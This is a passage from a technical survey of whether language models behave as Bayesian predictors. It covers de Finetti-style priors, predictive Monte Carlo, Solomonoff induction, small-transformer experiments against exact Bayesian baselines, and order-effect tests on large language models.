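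Ordinary text is not exchangeable, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different probabilities. Part of the idea still holds under a weaker condition. A predictor is Markov exchangeable if the probability it gives a sequence depends only on the first item and on how often each transition from one item to the next occurs. Such a predictor gives 00110 and 01100 the same probability, because both start with 0 and contain each of the four possible transitions once. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980 that if every item keeps recurring, a Markov exchangeable predictor amounts to a prior over Markov chains, which are sources where each item depends only on the one before. Aswadi and colleagues note that the same pattern extends to sources with longer fixed memories.

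In all these cases the prior is unique only because the theorem restricts what can count as a source. Without that restriction, a distribution over documents has many decompositions. You could treat the whole distribution as a single source with probability 1, or treat each document as its own source, with a prior equal to the document's probability. Both give exactly the same next-token predictions as a mixture of judges, novelists and chemists. So the claim that a language model has a prior over writers needs an assumption about what a writer is, which can't be derived from the predictions alone. Xie and colleagues, for example, assumed that every concept is a hidden Markov model.

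### Why a few predictions do not identify the prior

Even when every source is a coin with some probability θ of heads, the prior over θ is hard to find from short contexts. The probability of a head on the first toss is the average of θ under the prior. After one head, the probability of a second is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ. In general, predictions for the first *n* tosses depend only on the averages of θ, θ², …, θⁿ, so any two priors that share these averages give the same predictions for those tosses.

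For example, under the uniform prior, the first three powers of a coin's bias average 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. These averages are the same under a prior with two equally probable coins, whose biases are about 0.211 and 0.789. The two priors therefore give the same predictions for the first three tosses, including a 3/4 probability of another head after two heads. They first disagree on the fourth toss, where the probability of another head after three heads is 0.800 under the uniform prior and 0.778 under the two-coin prior. A trained network's own errors could easily hide this gap of 0.022, even though one prior allows every bias and the other allows only two.

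Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which two networks make the same average prediction from posteriors with different shapes. Each network estimates an unknown pair of coefficients (*w*₁, *w*₂) from one noisy measurement of *w*₁ + *w*₂, which came to 1. Under a bell-shaped prior, the posterior is a single hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that favours coefficients of exactly zero, the posterior has the same centre but a different shape. Both networks predict 0 on average for the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂, but the first posterior concentrates the difference near 0, while the second places it in two separate clusters on either side. Researchers who compare only the average predictions would conclude that the two networks have the same posterior.

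### Predictive Monte Carlo

To get round this, Aswadi and colleagues use predictive Monte Carlo, which the statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced for other purposes. It recovers the prior from long sequences that the network generates. For a network trained on coin tosses, the method starts with an empty context, samples a toss from the network's probabilities, appends it, and repeats this many times. The proportion of heads in the finished sequence is one sample from the network's implicit prior over biases. Hundreds of sequences give a histogram of the prior. Starting from some observed tosses instead of an empty context gives samples from the posterior.

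The method works because an exchangeable predictor that generates its own data behaves as if it had first picked a coin and then tossed it repeatedly. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads in a long sequence approaches that coin's bias, and by de Finetti's theorem, the bias varies from sequence to sequence according to the prior. For the two coins with biases 0.211 and 0.789, the proportions form two narrow peaks. For the uniform prior, they spread evenly from 0 to 1. These priors differed by 0.022 in one prediction, but the distributions of proportions are easy to tell apart. In a first demonstration, Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases. When it generated sequences from an empty context, the histogram of proportions was nearly flat. When they first supplied 32 tosses with only 5 heads, the histogram was close to the posterior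 given by Bayes' rule.

Aswadi and colleagues' method uses only next-token predictions, but many more of them than the comparisons they criticise. It takes them in long contexts that the network generates, where different priors lead to very different results. The method does go further than those comparisons towards examining the beliefs behind predictions, as they claim, but the prior it recovers is still a summary of the network's behaviour in the sense that it is inferred only from predictions.

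For other sources, the last step is different. For Markov chains, it is counting how often each item follows each other item in the generated sequence. For a linear relation between pairs of numbers, it is fitting a line by least squares. In every case, each generated token takes one run of the network, and the sequences must be finite, so the estimates are approximate.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems apply to the network's predictions only if those predictions are exchangeable, at least in the long run. The ideal minimiser's predictions are exchangeable because the training data are. A trained network only approximates the ideal minimiser, and small violations of exchangeability could accumulate over a long generated sequence. The histogram would then show drift in the network's outputs rather than a prior. Aswadi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that a real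 transformer meets the condition. Others have tested TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, but the tests needed so much sampling that they have been inconclusive so far.

It is unknown, as they also say, whether the method carries over to language models. The obstacle seems to me more than computational. For coins, the final step is obvious because the long-run proportion of heads is the source, but nobody knows which statistic of a long generated document would reveal the kind of writer behind it.

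### What a mixture costs

A mixture has to spread its probability over many sources, so it must predict worse than someone who knew the right one. The difference is surprisingly small. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability the mixture gives to a whole sequence *x*, and let *w* be the prior weight of one source *s*. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is *w P*<sub>s</sub>(*x*), so

$$M(x)\;\ge\; w\,P_s(x).$$

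Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 P_s(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

The total log loss of a sequence is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the mixture's regret against source *s* is at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. With 1,024 equally probable sources, the regret against any one of them is at most 10 bits over the entire sequence. That is at most 0.01 bits per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, and at most 0.00001 on a text of a million. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that the bound holds on every sequence. It doesn't depend on whether the source produced the text, so it limits the mixture's regret against its best member even when all its members are wrong.

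Over a continuous range of sources, any single bias has a weight of zero, so the bound no longer limits the regret. The regret can then grow, though slowly. The uniform prior over biases gives a run of *n* heads the probability 1/(*n* + 1), while a coin that always lands heads gives it 1. After 1,023 heads the regret is 10 bits, and it takes another 1,024 heads to add one more bit.

### Solomonoff induction

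If adding sources costs so little, one could try to include every source there is. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin later made rigorous, includes every source that a computer program can describe. It gives shorter programs more weight. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define its prior for a universal machine *U*, a computer that can run any program, as

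$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program in bits. If the machine reads a program made of random coin flips, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, and *M*(*x*) is the probability that the output starts with *x*. To predict the next symbol, we divide *M* of the sequence with the symbol added by *M* of the sequence without it, as in the derivation at the start of this section.

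A source's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Solomonoff's predictor gives the source a weight of about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so its regret is at most about *K* bits. For example, if a 5,000-bit program can compute the probabilities of a process that generates text, the predictor's regret against that process is at most about 5,000 bits, however long the text is. This holds even if no one knows beforehand what kind of process it is.

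But no computer can run this predictor. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all, so nobody can finish the sum. Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that any predictor that does well on all computable sequences must be uncomputable. Given a computable predictor of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and appending the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability (either one, if they are equal). This sequence is computable, yet the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol on it, while a predictor that used the same construction would lose nothing. A language model is also a computable predictor, so always appending the token to which it assigns the lowest probability produces a sequence that it predicts badly.

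One can approximate *M* from below by running more programs for longer, and the estimate never gets worse. Predictions lack this guarantee because they are ratios of two values of *M*, and Sterkenburg points out that further computation can make the estimate of a ratio worse.

Choosing a machine also means choosing a prior. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, which changes program lengths by at most a constant. This constant matters little on average over long sequences, but it can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence, since someone could build a machine on which that sequence has a one-bit program. Sterkenburg therefore rejects the claim that the method solves the problem of induction by providing a neutral prior.

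### Do language models approximate it?

Several researchers have proposed that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Both predict the next symbol from any kind of context and do well on log loss. Training a language model also shortens the code for its training text, as the previous section explained, and Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs.

This last point proves less than it seems to, because every predictor corresponds to some code, and so any predictor, as Sterkenburg observes, can be said to prefer what is simple by its own measure. A lower training loss means that the network's code suits the training text better, not that its code lengths resemble the lengths of the shortest programs on some universal machine. The derivation at the start of this section suggests that they would not, since the ideal minimiser for a collection of human text is the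 posterior predictive distribution for that collection's own mixture of sources.

To bring an ideal minimiser close to Solomonoff's predictor, one has to change the training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this by running random programs on a universal machine and training networks on the outputs. They limited the programs' length, number of steps and output length, because generating the data might otherwise never end. They prove that as these limits and the amount of data grow, the distribution of the data converges to a version of Solomonoff's prior. A network then converges to that prior too, if it has the capacity to represent it and training finds the right weights. They acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

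In their experiments, larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on program outputs also transferred what they had learned to other prediction tasks. For a simpler family of sources, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones, researchers can compute the ideal predictor exactly, and large transformers and LSTMs matched it. So standard networks can learn to average over a broad class of programs when trained on program outputs. The experiments don't show that training on human text has the same result. A good score by a text-trained model on the outputs of random programs would be weak evidence that it does, because many such outputs are simple patterns that other kinds of predictor can also learn.

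Sterkenburg's deeper objection is that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some universal machine. One can design the machine and a limit on computation so that, within the limit, the machine runs only that predictor. This applies to GPT-3 and equally to a program that always predicts a zero with probability 0.9, so we learn nothing about a language model by calling it an approximation to Solomonoff induction. He recommends asking instead which assumptions a network's training and architecture build in, and what kinds of data those assumptions suit.

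I think this objection defeats the loose form of the claim, but a stricter form that fixes the machine in advance and quantifies the gap could still hold. Bushnaq (2025) tries to prove something of this kind in *From SLT to AIT*, which considers a learner that starts with a uniform prior over all settings of a network's weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. The sources in this mixture are weight settings, so the mixture describes how the network learns from its training data, whereas the mixtures above described how it reads a context.

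As weights are continuous, each exact setting has a prior probability of zero, the same difficulty as with the uniform prior over biases. Bushnaq deals with it by grouping together the settings that behave almost alike. Choose any setting *w*\*, and let *V* be the fraction of all settings whose predictions, measured as log probabilities, stay within ε bits of those of *w*\* on every input. His bound for *N* predictions is then

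$$\text{expected loss of learner}\;\le\;\text{expected loss of } w^*+\log_2\frac{1}{V}+N\varepsilon.$$

If one weight setting in 1,024 behaves almost like *w*\*, not knowing *w*\* in advance adds at most 10 bits, plus the tolerance, to the learner's total loss. The learner therefore incurs little extra loss in learning functions that many weight settings can implement, just as Solomonoff induction does for functions with short programs. The bound assumes nothing about how the inputs arise, so it still holds if different kinds of input appear after training.

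To equate the two kinds of learning, one would also have to show that functions with short programs take up a large fraction of the weight settings. Bushnaq leaves this as a conjecture. He thinks it is probably false for network architectures in general, since a family of polynomials would meet his definition of a network and is unlikely to favour short programs. It might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he tried to prove this and failed. A network that simulates a program has many spare weights, and it is hard to let them take any value without interfering with the computation. In his constructions, each bit of program therefore required more than one bit of weights. Even a successful proof would be about a learner that averages over all weight settings, whereas ordinary training follows the gradient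 of the loss to a single one.

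## How closely trained networks match the Bayesian predictor

Ordinary training ends at a single setting of the weights, and the resulting network may predict quite differently from the ideal minimiser. Researchers can't measure this difference for human text because they have no way to compute the ideal predictions. They instead train small networks on sequences from artificial sources and compare the networks' predictions with the exact Bayesian predictions.

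### Sources with known answers

Feder and Urbanke draw new parameters, such as a new coin bias, for every training sequence. A network gains nothing by memorising them and can only learn what the sequences share, namely the family of sources and the prior over it. The reference predictor, "informed Bayes", is given the family and the prior but not the current sequence's parameters. It outputs the posterior predictive distribution, which minimises the expected training loss. Because it must infer the parameters from the context, it still has some regret against a predictor that is given them. The network's *gap* is its additional loss relative to informed Bayes.

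The simplest sources are coins. Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, then tested both on sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total log loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Restricting a Bayesian predictor's prior to the two biases lowered its loss by 2.290 bits. The difference between these two reductions is well within the sampling error.

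The other sources are Markov chains. In the "product source", each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and each number follows its own independent chain. A predictor that uses this structure has to estimate 128 transition probabilities instead of 4,096. When the table linking tokens to pairs was the same in every training sequence, a two-layer transformer learned to use it. Its gap reached 0.124 bits after 32 tokens but was below 0.01 bits after 1,024.

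The task is much harder if the table changes from sequence to sequence. Feder and Urbanke tested this with 16 tokens, each standing for a pair of numbers, the first from 1 to 2 and the second from 1 to 8. Informed Bayes averages over all 259,459,200 tables that differ in substance. Not knowing the right one can add at most log₂ 259,459,200, or about 28 bits, to its total loss, by the bound in the previous section. Over 1,024 predictions it added 27.5 bits. A network can't go through the tables one by one, so it has to work out from the context which tokens belong together. The table below gives the regret, in bits, after 1,024 tokens.

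| Predictor | Training sequences | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Bayes | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Bayes, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The two-layer transformers did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain, and four times as much training hardly helped. The eight-layer transformers came close to the ideal. They were also four times as wide as the two-layer ones, so the experiment shows that the task needs a larger network but not that it needs eight layers. Two four-layer networks with the same design and amount of training ended with regrets of 0.107 and 0.056, so it is risky to generalise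 from one run.

Feder and Urbanke found a similar pattern when all contexts shared an unknown preference for certain tokens. After 64 tokens, the gap was as large as 0.220 bits with two layers and below 0.007 bits with eight. They also trained transformers on unlabeled sequences from a mixture of three families. After four tokens, the four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits of a Bayesian predictor that averages over the families.

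### Predicting the network's mistakes

Training pushes a network towards informed Bayes on sequences like those in the training data, but the two may differ on other sequences. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out what informed Bayes would predict in several unusual situations, then tested whether the transformers predicted the same.

One test used the 64-token product source with the fixed table, but with its token labels shuffled at random. The new source is exactly as predictable as the old one, and a predictor with no assumptions about pairs would eventually learn it. But informed Bayes still uses the old table to read each token as a pair, and these pairs no longer follow two independent chains. Its prior gives no weight to sources of this kind, so no amount of context corrects the mistake. In the harder of two versions of the test, its regret should approach 2.237 bits per token as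 the context grows without limit. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer 2.309. The transformer had learned the assumption about pairs so thoroughly that it failed by almost the same amount as informed Bayes. The match was looser early on, with a difference of 0.209 bits after 32 tokens, which larger transformers reduced to about 0.06.

Another test replaced the transition probabilities of one or both chains after 256 tokens, without telling the predictors. Informed Bayes assumes that sources never change, so it adapts slowly, and two changes should add exactly twice as much regret as one. After 1,024 tokens, two changes had added 0.350 bits per token to the transformer's regret, close to twice the increase from one change (0.345). Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would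 show this doubling. The total regret after two changes is better evidence of Bayesian behaviour, because it was nearly the same for the transformer (0.416 bits) and informed Bayes (0.417).

The remaining tests concern what a network infers from one context about another. When a token appears for the first time, nothing in the sequence shows what tends to follow it. If all contexts favor some of the same next tokens, informed Bayes can still learn from what followed other tokens. In one such case, this reduced its loss by 0.799 bits relative to uniform guessing, and reduced a transformer's by 0.793. On a source without these shared tendencies, other contexts don't help, and a transformer trained on that source made almost uniform predictions. Feder and Urbanke also measured when copying whatever followed a token's earlier occurrence improves predictions. They compared a transformer trained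 on ordinary sequences with one trained on the same sequences in shuffled order. In one setting, copying improved the ordinary transformer's predictions by 0.263 bits each after 64 tokens, and the corresponding Bayesian gain was 0.262.

Feder and Urbanke's transformer trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins clearly departed from the Bayesian predictor on a sequence whose bias changes from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. Informed Bayes keeps favouring the 0.2 coin until the later heads have cancelled out the earlier tails. The transformer's predictions moved away from the 0.2 coin sooner, and at one point its loss was 0.174 bits lower. The transformer trained on coins of any bias stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference on such sequences. The training data probably explain the difference. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads in a sequence is equally common, so the second transformer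 was trained on all of them. Long sequences with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails almost never come from the 0.2 or 0.8 coin, so the first transformer's training loss hardly constrains its predictions on them.

### Inside the networks

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) examined the internal steps of small transformers as well as their predictions, because matching outputs do not show how a network computes them. In one task, each sequence pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs in a new random one-to-one arrangement and reveals the pairs one at a time. After five pairs, 15 outputs remain, and the Bayesian prediction for the next input gives each a probability of 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements, far too many to memorise. A transformer with 2.67 million weights learned the task, and the entropy of its predictions differed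 from the correct value by only about 0.003 bits on average.

Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages in the network's computation, which they interpret as setting up hypotheses, eliminating them and refining the confidence of the prediction. The first layer represents the inputs by nearly perpendicular vectors, which keeps them easy to tell apart. They removed attention heads (units that gather information from earlier tokens) one at a time and found that one head in this layer matters far more than any other. In the middle layers, attention narrows to the possibilities that the evidence hasn't ruled out. In the last layers, the internal states spread out along a curve, ordered by how uncertain the prediction should be.

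This interpretation fits the observations, but the task can't establish it, because Bayes' rule here reduces to spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs. A network that had only learned to exclude the outputs it had already seen would make the same predictions, and its attention might narrow in the same way. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, which shows that every layer matters but not that each performs a Bayesian update.

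In their other main task, the network has to track which of its five states a hidden Markov model is probably in, which requires more than exclusion. The start of each sequence gives the model's transition and emission probabilities, so the network has to apply them but not infer them. On sequences of the training length, 20 steps, the transformer's entropy was off by 0.000075 bits on average. On sequences of 50 steps, the error rose to 0.029 bits. A variant trained without attention in its top two layers was off by 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, so it too would have looked Bayesian if tested only at the training length, but its error at 50 steps was 1.79 bits.

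Agarwal and colleagues also compared transformers with LSTMs and Mamba. LSTMs did well on the matching task, which only requires remembering which outputs have appeared. They failed to track the hidden state, with an error of 0.411 bits, and scored only 0.5% on a task that required recalling a stored item from its cue. Mamba, a newer design that also keeps a running memory but lets each input control what it retains, tracked the hidden state with an error of 0.024 bits. Its final-layer representations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. It reached 97.8% on the recall task, after longer training than the transformer, which reached 100%. To explain these results, the researchers propose that Bayesian prediction combines three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs forward as a hidden state changes, and looking up stored items by content. On this account, transformers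 have all three, Mamba has the first two, and LSTMs have only the first.

The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The transformer in the comparison had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden states, more than 600 times that of the similarly sized transformer tuned for the task. Compared with that gap, Mamba's twofold advantage over the first transformer means little. LSTMs also learned in context from mixtures of hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so they can do this kind of inference in at least some settings. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe what each architecture achieved with their training procedure.

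### Which predictor training selects

The experiments so far trained networks on an unlimited supply of new sources. If all the training data instead come from a fixed set of coins, drawn in advance from the uniform prior, there are two natural candidates for the Bayesian predictor a network might match. The *memorising predictor* has a prior over only the training coins, while the *generalising predictor* has the uniform prior over all biases.

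The memorising predictor is the ideal minimiser for these data, but training doesn't always produce it. With few training sources, networks tend to end up close to it. Above a certain number of sources, called the *task-diversity threshold*, they come closer to the generalising predictor, even though this means a higher loss on the training distribution. With intermediate numbers of sources, a network may first behave like the generalising predictor and then, after more training, like the memorising one. Researchers call this *transient generalisation*.

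Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced both phenomena with urns of coloured balls, linear regression and a classification task. They explain them by a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has a lower training loss, but it needs a record of every training source. The generalising predictor needs only a general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were Bayesian updating between the two, with a prior that favours simplicity. After *N* training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

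$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right).$$

Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss. *K*<sub>M</sub> and *K*<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the network's behaviour. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of training steps, since networks improve more slowly as training goes on. The network's predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, where the memorising predictor's weight is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>).

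Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with *N* and can eventually tip the balance towards memorising. Setting η to zero gives the crossover time:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More training sources make the memorising predictor more complex. They can also reduce its advantage, because a large sample of coins resembles the full range of biases. Suppose α is 1/2 and extra sources double the complexity term and halve Δ*L*. Their ratio quadruples, and the crossover comes 16 times as late. With enough sources, the crossover may come too late for any realistic training run to reach, which would look like a threshold in the number of sources.

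The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, including in conditions left out of the fit. It used only three constants, fitted across 11 training runs in each set of experiments. In linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Among its new predictions was that the crossover time grows faster than in proportion to the number of sources. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this, although their last two measurements strayed from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula captures as a smaller penalty for complexity.

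Some researchers had called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that one should ask under which assumptions it is Bayesian. Given a strong enough preference for simplicity, the generalising predictor can be the rational choice even for a learner that has seen only a few coins. This reply is fair, but it makes it easier for a predictor to count as rational. The strength of the preference is one of the constants they fit to the networks, so their account describes networks as updating like a learner with that preference, without implying that anyone ought to have it. The account's high accuracy on new conditions still counts in its favour, because a wrong account of the trade-off could have failed there. Wurgaft and colleagues note two limitations. Their tasks leave only two serious candidate predictors,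 and the length of a compressed program may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement a predictor.

All these results come from comparing predictions, which can hide differences between posteriors, so Aswadi and colleagues used predictive Monte Carlo to check both the threshold and the transient generalisation. The recovered prior should cluster at the training sources for a memorising network and spread over the whole range for a generalising one. Both effects remained visible for urns, linear regression and Markov chains, so they are unlikely to be artefacts of comparing predictions.

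### Where the match breaks

Bayes' rule doesn't define a prediction for contexts that have zero probability in training. Suppose every training string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, and a user types a string that begins with b. No training source could have produced it, so the posterior over sources is undefined. A network still outputs something, and it might keep the numbers of a's and b's equal even though the order is already wrong, or it might do something else. Szilvia Ujváry and colleagues reported in 2025 that implicit Bayesian inference doesn't explain how networks behave on compositional prompts like this, which combine or break familiar rules in new ways. An explanation has to come from how the architecture and the training procedure generalise.

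A trained network can also fall short of the ideal minimiser on the distribution it was trained on. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan study a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one start. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and a goal at the end of one path. The network has to write out the path from start to goal. Only one answer is right, so the ideal minimiser makes no errors. A person can find the answer easily by tracing the path backwards from the goal.

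The trained networks instead chose the first step at random. During training, a network is given the correct path up to the node it has to predict, so for every step after the first, it can find the next node by looking up which connection leads on from the current one. It learns this rule quickly and then learns nothing about planning from those steps. Only the first step requires finding the right path from the goal, and learning this from a single token per example is apparently too hard. With five paths, choosing the first step at random adds log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, to the loss on that step. On a path of ten predicted nodes, this raises the average loss by only 0.23 bits per token, yet the network's own answers are wrong four times out of five.

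Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the networks solved the task when the answers in the training data ran backwards, from the goal to the start, which makes each step a simple lookup. Later work found remedies that don't reverse the answers. Arvid Frydenlund showed in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that networks can learn the task by ordinary next-token training in other settings, and that examples of the same graph with different goals help. Edward Hu and colleagues solved it in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) by training a network to predict both the token after an opening passage and the token before a closing one. A next-token predictor can therefore represent a good solution, and that solution has the lowest loss, but an easier rule can stop training from reaching it.

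### From toy sources to natural text

In controlled tests, next-token training has produced predictions very close to exact Bayesian ones, even when the network had to infer a hidden structure afresh in each sequence. The evidence comes from small cases, though. Feder and Urbanke's largest transformer has 26 million weights and a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and it was trained on millions of sequences generated by exactly the process it had to learn. They also say that matching the Bayesian predictor's loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

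The gap is probably wider for human text. Text has far more hidden structure than a table of 16 tokens, and small networks missed hidden structure in the experiments. Large language models are much bigger, but nobody knows how their size compares with the size needed to capture the structure of text. Real documents also differ from fresh draws from a fixed family, because some writers and passages recur many times, others appear once, and the mix changes over the years. Feder and Urbanke expect the correspondence to fail in such conditions, because there is then no informed Bayes predictor to imitate.

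They also apply their results to language models. On text outside the training distribution, they expect a model to keep making the same assumptions that worsen its predictions, however long the prompt is, and to adapt slowly when the source changes. The first prediction seems plausible for structure that the model's training excluded. The second applies less well to language models, because their transformers adapted slowly only after training on sequences that never changed source, whereas ordinary documents change topic, quote other people and switch between speakers. The predictor that minimises loss on such text would allow for changes of source, so a language model could adapt quickly and still be just as Bayesian.

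Researchers can calculate the Bayesian predictor's output for a coin or a Markov chain in advance and check whether a network matches it. They can't do this for natural text because the prior is unknown, and almost any single prediction could be Bayesian under some prior. To test pretrained models, they therefore have to look for patterns that no prior allows, such as predictions that depend on the order of examples when the order carries no information.

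## Order effects and other failures of coherence

Coin tosses are the simplest test case for such patterns. If a network predicts tosses as if they came from a mixture of coins, its predictions must meet two conditions, whatever its prior over the coins.

Under exchangeability, the order of past tosses does not affect the prediction for the next one. For example, with a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the probability that the fourth toss is a head is 3/5 whether the first three were head, head, tail or tail, head, head.

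The other is that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's, which statisticians call the martingale property. Under the uniform prior, the probability of a head after one head is 2/3. If the next toss is a head, the probability rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail, it falls to 1/2. The expected value is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{6}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

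A predictor that expected its probability to rise would have a reason to raise it now. The expectation uses the predictor's own probabilities, so the condition doesn't forbid drift on real data. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a predictor that starts with a lower probability of heads will usually, and correctly, raise it as it sees more tosses.

A predictor can meet the second condition but fail the first. For example, a program might start at 1/2 and always move halfway from its current probability to the latest outcome, counting a head as 1 and a tail as 0. From a probability *p*, it moves to (*p* + 1)/2 with probability *p* and to *p*/2 otherwise, so its expected next probability is *p*. But it gives 0.375 after a head and then a tail, and 0.625 after a tail and then a head, which no prior over coins can produce.

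The program's probabilities don't contradict one another, though. By the chain rule, next-token probabilities always multiply out to a single distribution over sequences, and this one suits a source whose recent outcomes matter most for predicting the next one. The probabilities are incoherent only when combined with the claim that order carries no information. A fair test therefore needs data whose order really carries no information, and even then a language model may not treat a list of zeros and ones as coin tosses.

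### Tests on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) contains the best-known objection to the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design. If the model's average prediction for patient 51 changes after it generates some of the later patients, it has learned something from data it made up, which they call an "introspective hallucination".

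In the main experiment, the researchers gave language models 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and sampled many continuations. They checked two consequences of the martingale property. Later tosses in a continuation should have the same average as the first, and the difference between two tosses should be uncorrelated with the toss before them. For comparison, they ran the same checks on a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior, though the choice of prior hardly affects the result after 50 tosses.

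In continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian predictor's range, and GPT-4 was the main exception. More models fell outside the range in continuations of 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short patient records written in words. In another test, as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 saw more tosses, their uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires.

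Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their results do falsify the strict version, in which language models predict such data exactly as a mixture of fixed sources would. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence against an approximate version, because rare lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss goes wrong at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses and in 63% of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues kept most of their tests short for this reason. They also suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than the largest GPT-3. If so, those failures are little evidence about the next-token objective.

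Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an assistant model, answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context, and recorded the next-token probabilities of the options at each step. On average, these probabilities shifted markedly over the first five or so answers and then settled. The shift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Further training that pulled the early predictions towards the later ones also reduced the shift.

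Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's real belief, which it can't express immediately. But the probabilities would also settle if the model merely tended to repeat the answers in its context. Less drift also didn't reliably improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On one set of commonsense questions, the five extra answers raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, the same as when the model answers only once. The average calibration error also rose, from 0.127 to 0.197. A predictor can satisfy both conditions perfectly without learning anything, by giving every toss a probability of 1/2.

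### What the failures cost

A network can violate both conditions and still perform well. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The networks consistently violated the conditions, even when they earned almost as much reward as a standard Bayesian method.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, build a reply to Falck and colleagues on this kind of gap. They concede that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data, and ask how much log loss the failures add. Let *b* be the Bayesian prediction, which is the same for every order of the examples. Let *q*<sub>g</sub> be the network's prediction when it reads them in order *g*, and let *q̄* be the average of these predictions over all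 the orders considered. Then

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{average}_g\, D(b\,\|\,q_g)}_{\text{regret with one order}}\;=\;\underbrace{D(b\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{regret after averaging}}\;+\;\underbrace{J}_{\text{gain from averaging}}.$$

*J* is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is zero only if the order does not change the probabilities of outcomes that can occur.

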